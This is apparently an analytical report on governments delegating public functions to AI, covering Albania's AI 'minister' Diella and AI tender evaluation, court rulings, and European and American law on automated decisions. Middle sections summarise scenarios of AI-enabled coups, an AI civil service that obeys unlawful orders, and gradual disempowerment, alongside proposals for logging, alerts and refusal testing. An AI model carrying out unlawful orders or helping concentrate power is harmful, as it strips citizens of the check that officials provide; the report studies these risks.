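According to Rama, the planned system would collect data about each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to gather paperwork and officials can't tamper with it. It would also take over drafting technical specifications, calculating the maximum price, and reviewing and evaluating the bids. Anyone with an objection could have the whole process checked by hand.

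Suppose a town is buying school buses, and the system excludes the cheapest bidder because an out-of-date register lists a tax bill that the firm paid last week. An official who has to approve the exclusion could notice the error. If the exclusion instead takes effect immediately and an official reviews it only when the firm complains, the decision is unsupervised, even though it can still be checked manually.

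The government's statements fit more than one delegation level. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that Rama presented a model for centralised purchasing in which AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, which suggests a preparatory role. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* also reports that the government will not hand procurement exclusively to Diella. But evaluating the bids is most of the decision in a tender, and an official who signs the resulting ranking may have little to add. The government could clarify which level applies by naming the post that signs each award and publishing how often its holder departs from the system's ranking.

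Historical data is a problem here, as it is for Abu Dhabi's personnel system. Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders could learn to prefer firms that won through hidden corruption, and advises the procurement agency to remove tenders flagged for corruption from the training data. That helps with known cases, but successful corruption is hard to find, so some of it will remain in the data.

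### Two decrees and a procurement law

Diella's title is based on two presidential decrees. Decree 331 of September 12, 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister, and decree 333 of September 15 appointed the cabinet. Both gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running the "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. Neither decree is an enabling act or describes any power that Diella could use.

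The legal basis for AI in tenders is older and less well known. Parliament amended the procurement law in 2024, more than a year before Diella's appointment, and the change took effect on March 20 of that year, according to European Movement Albania. Brojka lists four permitted uses:

- helping to draft requests for proposals
- supporting electronic auctions and the "dynamic purchasing system", an electronic purchasing procedure
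- freezing and unfreezing tenders automatically when someone files a complaint
- monitoring how suppliers carry out their contracts

Brojka's list doesn't include evaluating ordinary bids, although this is central to what Rama has promised. The closest item is the electronic auction, in which software can rank bids by price, but that doesn't assess the quality of a hospital design, for example. The government may therefore need a further amendment before its system can do everything in the plan. Brojka also finds the 2024 text too general because it doesn't specify how the state will buy the AI, who will monitor it or which institution is liable when it fails. Brojka sent AKSHI questions about this and had received no reply when the paper came out in May 2026.

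### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of Albania's parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the two decrees that concern Diella, the country's AI minister. They argued that the President had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. Their argument was broader than the one against SKAI's board seat in Kazakhstan, where a regulator argued that only a natural person can be a director.

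The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026 and published its reasons on November 9. Both main grounds were procedural, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The decrees were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules, so the court could not review them in the abstract as it would a law. The members of parliament also could not bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had not identified a power of their own that the decrees infringed. The court therefore did not rule on the merits of their complaint.

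Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the challenge to the decrees on Diella, but found that they had not made Diella a member of the cabinet or an official of any constitutional body. Diella is an AI program without legal personality, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it, according to the passages of the ruling quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The judgment therefore gives the government little support for claiming that Albania has an AI minister.

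The judgment also limits what the tender system may do. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court held that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official or public body. That body remains responsible for whatever it does through AI. Any use of AI whose results can affect people's rights needs a clear and foreseeable legal framework, with human oversight and protection against bias. It must also be possible to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data.

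The last condition resembles a stop rule without a threshold. To apply it, the government would have to decide which signs of manipulation trigger a suspension, who orders it, and how to run tenders while the system is off. Rama's description of the project covers none of this.

Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented, arguing that the court should have decided the case on its merits and that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. In a separate opinion, a third judge agreed with the result but thought the first procedural ground was enough. The judge worried that the additional reasoning could make later cases harder to bring, because courts don't normally reopen a matter they have settled.

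The ruling is final, so the next challenge will probably come from someone else. A firm that loses a contract after an AI evaluation would have a concrete decision to contest and a financial interest in doing so, but no firm can be in that position until the system is in use.

### The actor's lawsuit

Diella has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who agreed to their use for the e-Albania assistant. In February 2026 Bisha sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a state-owned company and Rama. Bisha says the contract covered a digital assistant, not a political role, and wants the court to suspend the "minister" until a final ruling, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* reported that the contract was due to expire in December 2025. The government's media agency called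 the lawsuit "meaningless" and welcomed the chance to settle it in court. No judgment had become public by early December 2026.

A government that buys a chatbot and later gives it a different role may find that its rights to the voice, data or software don't cover the new role, so it should check every licence again before making the change. The dispute isn't about how well the software works. If Bisha wins, the state could presumably replace the face and keep the software, so the case threatens the avatar more than the procurement plan.

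### The investigation at AKSHI

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, along with the owners of two technology companies, and a court has reportedly ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Nobody had been indicted by August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The accusations remain unproven, and Diella's development was reportedly not among the suspect tenders.

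The case is still relevant to the procurement plan because AKSHI led the working group on AI in procurement. Someone who wants to favour a firm no longer needs to bribe the evaluator if they can influence the specifications, the weight given to each criterion or the data in the registers. A biased setting could affect every tender in the country, rather than the few a bribed official affects. The state should have people outside the agency review those settings and keep a record of every change to them.

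One of the allegations also bears on Rama's promise of manual checks. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to force the withdrawal of appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A check that begins only when a losing bidder complains is of little use if bidders are afraid to complain, but an outside auditor could check tenders at random without waiting for a complaint.

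AKSHI will now operate alongside Albanian Digital Solutions, a new state-owned company that is supposed to recruit specialists by paying more than private firms do. Higher pay may attract better engineers but doesn't create independent oversight.

### The government's defence

Rama's main defence is that Albanian procurement is already better than its reputation. At the May press conference, he compared it with procurement in the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030.

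| Measure | Albania | EU average |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with only one bidder | 23.5% | 32.3% |
| Bidders per procedure | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Public works procedures with only one bidder | 12% | 14% |

Albania looks respectable on these measures. But people ran those tenders, so the figures are no evidence for AI. If anything, they suggest that ordinary reforms can do a good deal, such as creating a central purchasing body to take over tenders from ministries. Counting bidders also misses collusion, since three firms that have agreed in advance who will win still count as three bidders.

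The figures would be more useful as a baseline. If Albania tests its system in 2027, it could first run the AI in shadow mode alongside human evaluators and have outside experts examine every tender on which they disagree. Comparing the share of single-bidder contracts and the number of upheld complaints before and after the system went into use would then show whether either had changed. The government has not announced such a test.

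Its stronger argument is about traceability. Software can record each input and step, whereas a human committee can rank bids for reasons that never appear in the file. Rama has promised that the process will be "fully traceable". This would be an improvement on many procurement offices, provided that the log includes the instructions and settings behind each score and that outsiders can read it.

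### El Salvador's agreement with Google

El Salvador's arrangement has attracted less ridicule than Albania's and involves far more money. In 2023 the government signed a seven-year agreement with Google to modernise public services, including health care and education, and the legislature then passed a law to carry it out. El Salvador's arrangement therefore has a firmer legal basis than Albania's, although a law that funds a technology agreement doesn't necessarily permit software to make decisions about citizens.

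Some accounts value the agreement at up to $500 million, and others at $500 million or more. Spread evenly over seven years, $500 million is about $71 million a year, or roughly $12 for each of the country's 6 million people. Whether the figure is a maximum or a minimum would matter a great deal to a new government that wanted to leave after four years, having paid about $286 million. If it is a maximum, the government might owe little more than the cost of the services it has used, but if it is a guaranteed minimum, the other $214 million could still be due.

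The agreement runs until 2030, beyond the legislative elections of 2024 and 2027, so legislators who had no part in approving it will vote on budgets that pay for it. The provisions of the law that matter most to them oblige later budgets to include the payments, restrict access to documents and set the conditions for ending the arrangement. The limits on access make the other two harder to judge, because a legislator who can't see the invoices can't tell whether the state is paying for services or for a minimum commitment.

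In 2026 the government extended the use of Google's AI in public health care, which drew criticism. The delegation level is especially important here, because an AI that summarises a patient's history for a doctor is preparing a decision, while one that determines whether a patient with chest pain sees a doctor today is making one, even if the health ministry calls it a booking tool. To show that triage of this kind is safe, the ministry would need to follow up the patients the system classified as well and count the serious illnesses it missed.

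### Bermuda's small contract

Bermuda is a British territory with its own parliament and budget. Its two-year, $2.1 million contract starts with ten priorities, or about $105,000 a year for each. At Bermuda's prices, that might pay for one specialist. The island has about 64,000 residents, so it is spending roughly $16 per person a year, compared with $100 in the example state.

A budget that small limits the damage if the work fails. It also limits what the firms can test, because connecting software to an old tax or licensing system can easily cost more than $105,000. The government may get better evidence by finishing two or three of the ten priorities than by starting all of them.

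The phrase "AI-powered island" does not indicate who decides a case, so a member of parliament would have to ask each of the ten separately. The contract's short term helps because the government must decide again when it ends. Before then, officials need to find out which services would stop working if the three firms left.

### Sensay Island

Sensay Island, which sometimes appears in lists of AI-run countries, is a company's proposal for a private island. Sensay, which makes AI replicas of people, wants a council of replicas of historical figures to govern it. Buying an island wouldn't make Sensay a state. The law of the country the island belongs to would still apply, and a resident could take a dispute with the council to that country's courts. The project might yield evidence about how people respond to an AI council, but it can't show how a government delegates a public function or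 takes one back.

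## Whether to delegate at all

A government should decide whether to delegate any function to AI before it compares vendors. Abu Dhabi has promoted its programme mainly on speed and Albania on corruption-free tenders, while critics in Albania and Kazakhstan have argued mostly about legality. More fundamentally, supporters argue that many states no longer have enough people to do their work. Opponents reply that human officials help keep a government lawful, and some add that a private firm has no right to rule on citizens' affairs, even if it does the job well.

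### Too few people for the work

A country of 400,000 people needs most of the same laws and registers as a country of 40 million, but has a hundredth of the people to run them. Good software also costs a small country nearly as much as a large one. In *The Agentic State*, a white paper that argues for agents throughout government, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) report that Estonia has spent millions of euros redesigning its services for major life events, such as the birth of a child. They expect agents to put together a service for each person from existing rules and data, at almost no extra cost.

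The paper's lead author, Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the public sector in most countries is running out of staff. Across much of the rich world, the average age of doctors, teachers and back-office employees is over 50, so automation would often fill posts that people have left.

Even a small staff shortage creates a growing backlog. If each of the example state's 600,000 annual decisions takes an hour of staff time, the work needs about 360 people. With 18 of those posts empty, the staff fall behind by 30,000 decisions a year. After three years the backlog is 90,000 decisions, or about eight weeks' work for a full staff.

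Restaurant owners in New York wait about 18 months for permission to put tables outside. Ilves thinks agents could complete almost any public service within a minute, including complex permits. Even Estonia hasn't automated café permits, because officials have to judge photographs of the pavement and assess risks, which older software couldn't do. But part of the delay in New York comes from a review by the local community board, which an agent can't speed up unless the city decides to give neighbours less time to object.

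Supporters also expect AI to treat people more fairly. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that advanced AI would apply rules more predictably than officials, who differ from one another and from one day to the next. They discuss the American tax authority's audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. Its software selects these returns because they are simple enough for fixed rules to process, and Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of the audits. More capable AI could also examine the complicated returns of the rich. That would be an improvement, but the old software was unfair even though it applied its rules consistently.

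*The Agentic State* acknowledges that its first version leaves out AI safety, ethics and sovereignty, and warns that many current AI projects will fail. It also envisions AI doing much more than helping officials. In the back office, agents would decide cases according to performance targets and pass only the unusual ones to people, which would make these at least supervised decisions.

### Citizens with AI of their own

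Even a government that avoids AI will receive applications, complaints and lawsuits written with it. The Economist's *How AI is breaking the British state* reports that the backlog in Britain's employment tribunals rose by 55% in a year, largely because of AI-assisted claims. Such surges are called "agentic flooding".

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for such flooding in 12 countries. They started with 2,288 services and kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made applying easier, demand had changed to match, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases. In 87% of them, people had used language models to produce legally sophisticated text. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

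The method can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. Still, officials pointed to AI in 58 of the cases, and it is unlikely that all of them were mistaken. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The same rise in the example state would take its courts from 30,000 filings a year to 46,500, with the same number of judges.

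The quickest response is to make applying harder again, through fees, in-person appointments or limits on how often someone can file. Ilves calls this "tragic", because it turns away people who are reacting to bad services. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, expects it to start an arms race between government and citizens that both lose. Loosemore wants governments to clarify their rules instead, and accepts that this would remove the grey areas.

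Schmitz and colleagues also worry about fairness, because such barriers deter poor and vulnerable people most. But they found only moderate strain so far, and they expect the barriers to stop most floods. Flooding is therefore a better reason to redesign services than to delegate decisions. Structured forms and digital identity checks would remove much of the load while officials kept making the decisions. But a redesign can take years, so a government has to begin before the flood arrives.

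Samuel Hammond, who has co-written with Bullock (and is not the Hammond of the flooding study), expects worse. His essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) includes a scenario in which governments change little while everyone else adopts AI. By the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and commercial disputes move to private arbitration. Public services lose users much as New York's taxis lost riders to ride-hailing apps, when the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years.

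The essay is speculation, as Hammond acknowledges, and a taxi passenger can switch provider far more easily than a taxpayer can. Hammond also warns of a scenario in which the state hands more and more administrative work to private providers until it is little more than a set of contracts. A ministry that gives a vendor its case files and lets its own experts leave could bring about the same result sooner. The essay supports a state learning to use AI itself much more strongly than it supports buying a finished service from outside.

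### Officials who can refuse

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, begins *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* with the fact that leaders need other people to carry out their orders. Officials and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, or carry it out so slowly that it fails. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. AI that simply obeys would remove this check. Even a perfectly reliable system can serve a leader who is staging a coup, so making AI more reliable doesn't solve the problem.

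Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which a civil service loses the ability to refuse orders. A popular president orders AI into every part of the executive and insists that it put presidential directives first, with minimal checks for legality. Some officials resign in protest, but the president replaces human staff with loyal AI anyway.

That scenario assumes AI far more capable than the models of early 2025, but an ordinary licensing platform could cause a smaller version of the problem. A minister might want to delay business licences for opposition supporters. In an office of 40 officials, most would have to go along, and any of them could leak the order. On a platform, one administrator could add a line to the instructions, and it would apply to every new application that afternoon.

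Supporters can answer that officials are an unreliable check. Many have carried out unlawful orders, and an official who can stall a bad order can also stall a lawful reform or hold up a permit for a bribe. Forethought concedes that AI is in principle much easier to audit than people, because it creates records other AI systems can search. A spoken order to 40 officials might leave no trace, whereas the minister's extra line would appear in a log, though this is a safeguard only if someone outside the minister's control reads it.

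A vendor might also refuse certain uses, as Anthropic did with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Forethought doubts that companies can generally police how governments use their models, because contracts often forbid the companies to keep any data on that use.

### Forethought's proposals

Forethought wants legislatures to set rules for government AI before a crisis, starting with the armed forces, intelligence, surveillance and policing. It suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and requiring several people to authorise its use. Forethought wrote mainly for the United States, but many of its other ideas would suit a licensing office in a small state.

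| Proposal | What a small state would need |
|---|---|
| Log all government use of AI and keep the logs as official records | A change to its records law, and storage |
| Send automatic alerts about suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body | A court or committee with staff who can investigate them |
| Let officials in national security report misuse to the legislature | A law protecting them |
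| Train government AI to follow the law and not just instructions | The model maker's cooperation |
| Buy critical systems from several independent suppliers | A larger budget and more technical staff |
| Give legislators and judges their own AI tools and experts | Money, and recruits who are already scarce |

Almost any parliament can achieve the first three. The fourth is difficult, because a country of 400,000 people has little influence over how a large AI company trains its models. It could still test several models with unlawful instructions and buy the one that refuses most reliably.

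Forethought also wants outside groups to track government AI purchases through freedom of information requests, and AI researchers to agree on uses they will not support. It admits that some of its rules may slow adoption and prefers those that sacrifice little capability. By that standard, logging is an easy choice, while using several suppliers for every system may not be worth it for a small state.

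### States that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower danger that doesn't depend on a bad leader. Governments look after their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This need encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI comes to do most of the work and produce most of the tax revenue, a government loses less by ignoring its voters, even if it still holds elections.

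Their evidence comes partly from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 position paper, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia at least, where the stronger point is that citizens have little say. Norway is a counterexample, because it has large oil revenues and its government answers to voters. It was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people heavily.

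This argument is weak against a single pilot, because replacing a few hundred licensing staff doesn't change the tax base or the army. The argument is stronger against a plan to put agents into half of a government's work. Even then, we can't learn much from the programmes in the UAE and Kazakhstan, because both countries had large oil revenues long before they adopted AI.

A successful pilot wouldn't refute the argument either, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better services while its citizens gradually lost influence over it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as one of their shared assumptions, and this one has held up well so far. It is less certain that efficient offices would lead to unresponsive politics. A government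 that takes that risk seriously should track whether citizens can still get a decision changed, as well as how quickly they receive one.

### Private power, even when a firm uses it well

The objections so far concern the possible consequences of delegation. Volokh (2026), writing about privatisation in general, distinguishes critics who judge it by its results from those who would call it unjust even if a private system did at least as well as a public one. The political scientist Chiara Cordelli takes the second position in *The Privatized State*.

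In *The Privatized State*, Cordelli argues that people are free only if nobody can impose their will on them unilaterally. Public administration can meet that condition when it acts for everyone under democratic control. When a government systematically hands its functions to firms, citizens' rights come to depend on "the merely unilateral will of private actors" (quoted in Maffettone's review of the same title). According to Catalyst's *Democracy Is the Answer to Privatization* (2023), Cordelli holds that greater efficiency or fairness can't make up for this.

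For the café owner, the problem arises when the law leaves a question open, such as whether a lamp post counts as an obstacle on the pavement. If the vendor's engineer settles this while configuring the software, someone who answers to a company has decided what the owner may do. Cordelli's objection would apply even if the engineer chose sensibly.

A vendor could reply that it only carries out the ministry's instructions. This is less convincing for a language model than for a payroll program. A payroll program has almost nothing to interpret, while governments buy language models partly because they can handle cases the rules don't fully cover. A ministry could answer much of the objection by having its own officials decide all such cases and approve every later change, but this takes skilled staff that small states lack.

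Cordelli applies the objection to private prisons and welfare offices, so a government that accepts it should review its older contracts as well as those for AI. In another essay titled *The Privatized State*, Icardi reports that Cordelli wants constitutional limits on privatisation. Until then, private firms that exercise public power would have moral duties in how they use it, but the arrangement would remain illegitimate.

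### Whether public ownership is enough

Cordelli's objection mostly does not apply to a platform that the state owns and its officials control. Cordelli accepts that officials can exercise discretion legitimately within the right institutions and with the right professional ethos. If a ministry writes the rules, runs the software and answers to parliament for the results, no private actor decides whether the café gets its tables.

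Governments often own only part of the AI systems they use. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations, and Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A state can own such a tool while a company decides how the underlying model behaves. Kazakhstan's SKAI comes closer to full public ownership because a ministry owns its language model.

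Public ownership doesn't guarantee democratic control either. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that policymaking by officials faces objections similar to those Cordelli raises against private firms. A state-owned platform could make the problem worse if a few technicians set the rules for every office and parliament never sees them.

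In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Dorfman and Harel argue that a decision made by an algorithm can't count as one made in the name of the public. This would rule out algorithmic decisions, supervised or not, whoever owns the system. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) likewise warns that its concerns would probably remain even if engineers fixed bias and opacity. Officials could still use AI for advice and preparation, provided they really made the decision.

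I don't expect every government to accept this view, since ordinary software already calculates taxes and pensions in the state's name. The view is more persuasive for decisions that require judgement, where the applicant may reasonably expect reasons from someone who can be held responsible.

### Privacy objections

Privacy International, a campaign group, objects that outsiders can't see how government AI, whether built in-house or bought, stores and uses data about citizens and public servants. It argues that essential public services should meet a higher standard of privacy. A good reason to agree is that residents, unlike a shop's customers, can't go elsewhere if the government misuses their data, such as their tax returns.

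The group also worries that governments are becoming customers and business partners of the companies they are supposed to regulate. British officials told the group that their arrangements with AI firms were "collaborations", not "procurement". An auditor should check whether such an arrangement escapes the disclosure rules that apply to an ordinary purchase.

Privacy International compares public spending on AI with past subsidies for oil and tobacco. The comparison is loose, since a ministry that buys software gets a service in return. But Privacy International is right that a government has more power to demand safeguards before it depends on a supplier. Abu Dhabi's ban on OpenAI training models with its data addresses one risk, but residents can't learn from it which officials can search their records or how long the system keeps them.

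### Better tools for named officials

In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders take a position between full delegation and refusal. They want AI to strengthen individual people in government instead of automating the decisions of a central authority. For example, they are open to judges choosing AI tools for their own work but worry about one company's product spreading through the whole judiciary.

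In *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) don't oppose automating routine work. They suggest that AI could do the first review of documents in American disability claims, where about 30,000 people a year die waiting for a decision. They also want agencies to disclose each use of AI, and independent inspectors to enforce ethical rules with the backing of law.

For a ministry, this means stopping at advice and preparation, with a named official responsible for each decision. Preparation alone would still bring most of the staff savings. If reviewing each file takes five minutes, preparation would cut the example state's staff from 360 to about 30, and moving on to supervised decisions would cut only 28 or 29 more. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, preparation would still cut the staff to 120.

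These figures leave out the people who maintain the platform and handle complaints, and they depend on the drafts being good enough to save time. Even so, they suggest that a state can get most of the savings while people still make the decisions.

The middle position has weaknesses. Thirty officials are easier to pressure or replace than 360. If each official chooses a different model, two café owners with identical drawings may get different answers, so a ministry has to trade some consistency for independence. It could give everyone the same tool while letting each official depart from its advice without a manager's permission.

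### Facts that would help to decide

A government can find out fairly quickly whether it has a staffing problem by counting the vacancies and expected retirements in each office and measuring how long files wait for an official. If most of the delay comes from a legal waiting period or a missing document, agents will save less than their supporters expect.

It is harder to predict how much citizens' use of AI will raise demand, and whether fees and identity checks will still limit it once agents can complete whole applications. In most flooding cases so far, people have submitted the AI-written text themselves. A ministry could record the number and length of submissions every month and look for changes that new laws or economic conditions don't explain.

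It is also unclear how often officials stop unlawful orders in everyday administration, and how often they obstruct lawful ones. The South Korean case shows that refusal can matter a great deal in a crisis, but it offers little evidence about routine work such as licensing. Court judgments, ombudsman files and confidential staff surveys could give a rough estimate.

It is easier to test whether AI would refuse in their place. Before buying a platform, a ministry could have outsiders give the AI a few hundred unlawful instructions, such as delaying licences for the minister's opponents, and count how many it carries out. The outsiders should then check whether one administrator can switch off the refusals without anyone else finding out.

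## Which functions the law allows a government to hand over

The law reserves some functions for officials, even when they are worth delegating. A legal adviser can settle most cases by asking four questions in order. Is the act an exercise of public power? If so, may the state give that power to an outside body? May a machine exercise it, regardless of who owns the machine? What must the affected person be able to do about the result? If the answer to the second or third question is no, the government needs a new law, or in some countries a new constitution, before it can proceed. The answers vary by country, so the rules below are models to compare with a government's own law.

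### Public power

An authority exercises public power when it changes what somebody may do, must pay or will receive, without needing their agreement. It does this when it refuses a café owner permission for tables, but not when it buys printers for the permit office or, usually, when it gives information. German law prescribes no particular form for official advice, so an authority can leave it to a chatbot, according to *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a chapter in an Italian law journal's survey of automated administration.

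An act that looks technical can still be an exercise of public power. On some German motorways, algorithms set the speed limit in real time, and lawyers can classify each limit as a legal order to drivers. They can classify traffic light signals the same way. A transport ministry that calls its platform "traffic management" may therefore be delegating public power without realizing it.

In Finland, by contrast, a private company could take over a telephone service for taxpayers by simple agreement, because its staff made no decisions about anyone's tax. The case appears in *New elements in the organisation and functioning of the Public Administration* (2026), the Supreme Administrative Court of Finland's answers to a questionnaire for European administrative judges.

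### Powers that may leave the state

Section 124 of Finland's constitution allows a public administrative task to be delegated to anyone other than a public authority only under an Act of Parliament. The delegation must be necessary for doing the task properly, and it must not endanger basic rights, legal remedies or good governance. Only public authorities may perform tasks that involve a significant exercise of public power.

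The court's examples of significant power are using force at one's own discretion, inspecting a home and imposing an administrative penalty. Issuing routine permits does not count as significant power, so an Act can let a qualified company do it. Private firms already carry out vehicle inspections, according to Suomi.fi's government guide *Indirect public administration*.

Section 124 also requires the Act itself, not just the ministry's contract with a vendor, to specify which tasks may be delegated and on what conditions, including who supervises the firm and whether its staff are liable for mistakes as officials would be. Finland's Passport Act, for example, requires the police to supervise a company that checks and delivers passports, and subjects the company's employees to criminal liability for official acts. This is harder to arrange for an AI platform because prosecutors cannot charge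 a model. An Act delegating tasks to such a platform would have to identify the people responsible for its decisions.

In principle, Finnish law also bars a firm from subcontracting a task delegated to it. Passport delivery was an exception because the work was fairly technical and the police had to approve the subcontractor. If a separate company makes the AI model and its choices affect who gets a permit, a Finnish ministry would probably need the Act to cover that company too.

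American law focuses on who has the final say. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set working hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Court objected that private persons often have interests opposed to those of the people they would govern. Four years later, it upheld a different statute, under which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

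In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied both cases to a private non-profit company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculate a charge on telecoms firms. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The company may not make policy, it must ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear, and anyone it wrongs can have the FCC review the matter afresh.

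The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court replied that it doesn't matter how often an agency disagrees, as long as a recommendation can't take effect without the agency's approval. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI vendors, an official who signs 400 AI-written drafts a day satisfies this rule, though the applicant may still have other grounds to complain.

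Supervised decisions are riskier under American law because they take effect unless an official intervenes. The FCC's charge also counted as approved if the agency did nothing for 14 days, but the Court accepted this because the FCC had reviewed the figures before publishing them. When a platform sends out refusals that no official has seen, there is no such earlier review. An agency could argue that the software is its own tool and that it has delegated nothing to the vendor. This argument is more convincing if the agency's own staff configure the software and settle every question of interpretation.

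Israel's Supreme Court went further in November 2009, when it struck down a law permitting the country's first privately run prison. The majority held that putting prisoners under the authority of a profit-seeking company violates their rights to liberty and dignity, even if the company's prison is no worse than the state's. The argument resembles Cordelli's objection to private power, but the case concerned only one unusually severe power. The ruling didn't concern AI, but a government should expect the same argument if a vendor's platform decides which prisoners go into isolation.

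### Powers that a machine may exercise

A state that owns its platform avoids the objections to private firms, but the law may still require a human decision. In Austria, an official currently has to approve every decision under the general law on administrative procedure. The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a ministry's draft law, accept that this requirement rules out full automation and propose a new legal basis for it.

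Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal shed. A margin of appreciation is the freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met, with only limited court review, as when examiners grade an oral exam.

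A provision that permits full automation can be as short as one sentence. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* reproduces the one-sentence provision for broadcasting fees, which also repeats the ban on discretion. Few such provisions exist, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give broadcasting fees and vehicle registration as the main practical examples so far.

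German scholars disagree about whether section 35a lets an authority automate decisions that depend on vague terms such as "prevailing public interest". The section seems to allow it, because courts can fully review how an authority applies such a term, which leaves the authority no margin of appreciation. But these terms are too complex for conventional software, so some scholars would limit the section to simple decisions, although its legislative history doesn't support this reading. The dispute mattered little when no software could attempt such judgements. Language models can now attempt them, so a parliament that wants people to make these judgements should say so in the law.

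Other German laws are looser. The tax and social security codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Bavaria's 2022 digital law does not ban automating discretionary decisions, but it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly. These laws depend more on finding the cases that need a person. The tax code provides three ways to find them: software that flags anomalies, random checks by staff, and a section of the tax return where taxpayers can ask for an official.

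Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, are closer to section 35a. An authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it calls for individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must apply rules that people wrote in advance based on the law, which excludes a model that learns its rules from past decisions. Abu Dhabi's food-import checks might fit the Finnish design if ordinary software applies them, but not if a language model interprets the policy afresh for each shipment.

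Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies on top of these national rules. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, but governments mostly need the third exception, which covers decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's rights and interests. The article covers only natural persons, so a company that applies for a permit can't rely on it.

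A decision can fall under Article 22 even if an official signs it. Schufa, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing such a score is an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan. By the same logic, a ministry that nearly always follows its platform's draft refusals may need a law authorising automated decisions. An American agency in that position could point to its formal power to reject the drafts, but a European one has to show that its officials use that power. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who objects that the person affected will find it hard to prove heavy reliance. A ministry could help by publishing how often its officials depart from the drafts.

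### The American argument for machine decisions

The United States has no general equivalent of section 35a or Article 22. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing American law can accommodate decisions by machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules.

Congress may delegate power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Coglianese and Lehr think machine learning fits this requirement well because it needs a goal that people have specified precisely, such as predicting which workplaces will have accidents. An algorithm also lacks the selfish interests that troubled the Supreme Court in *Carter Coal*.

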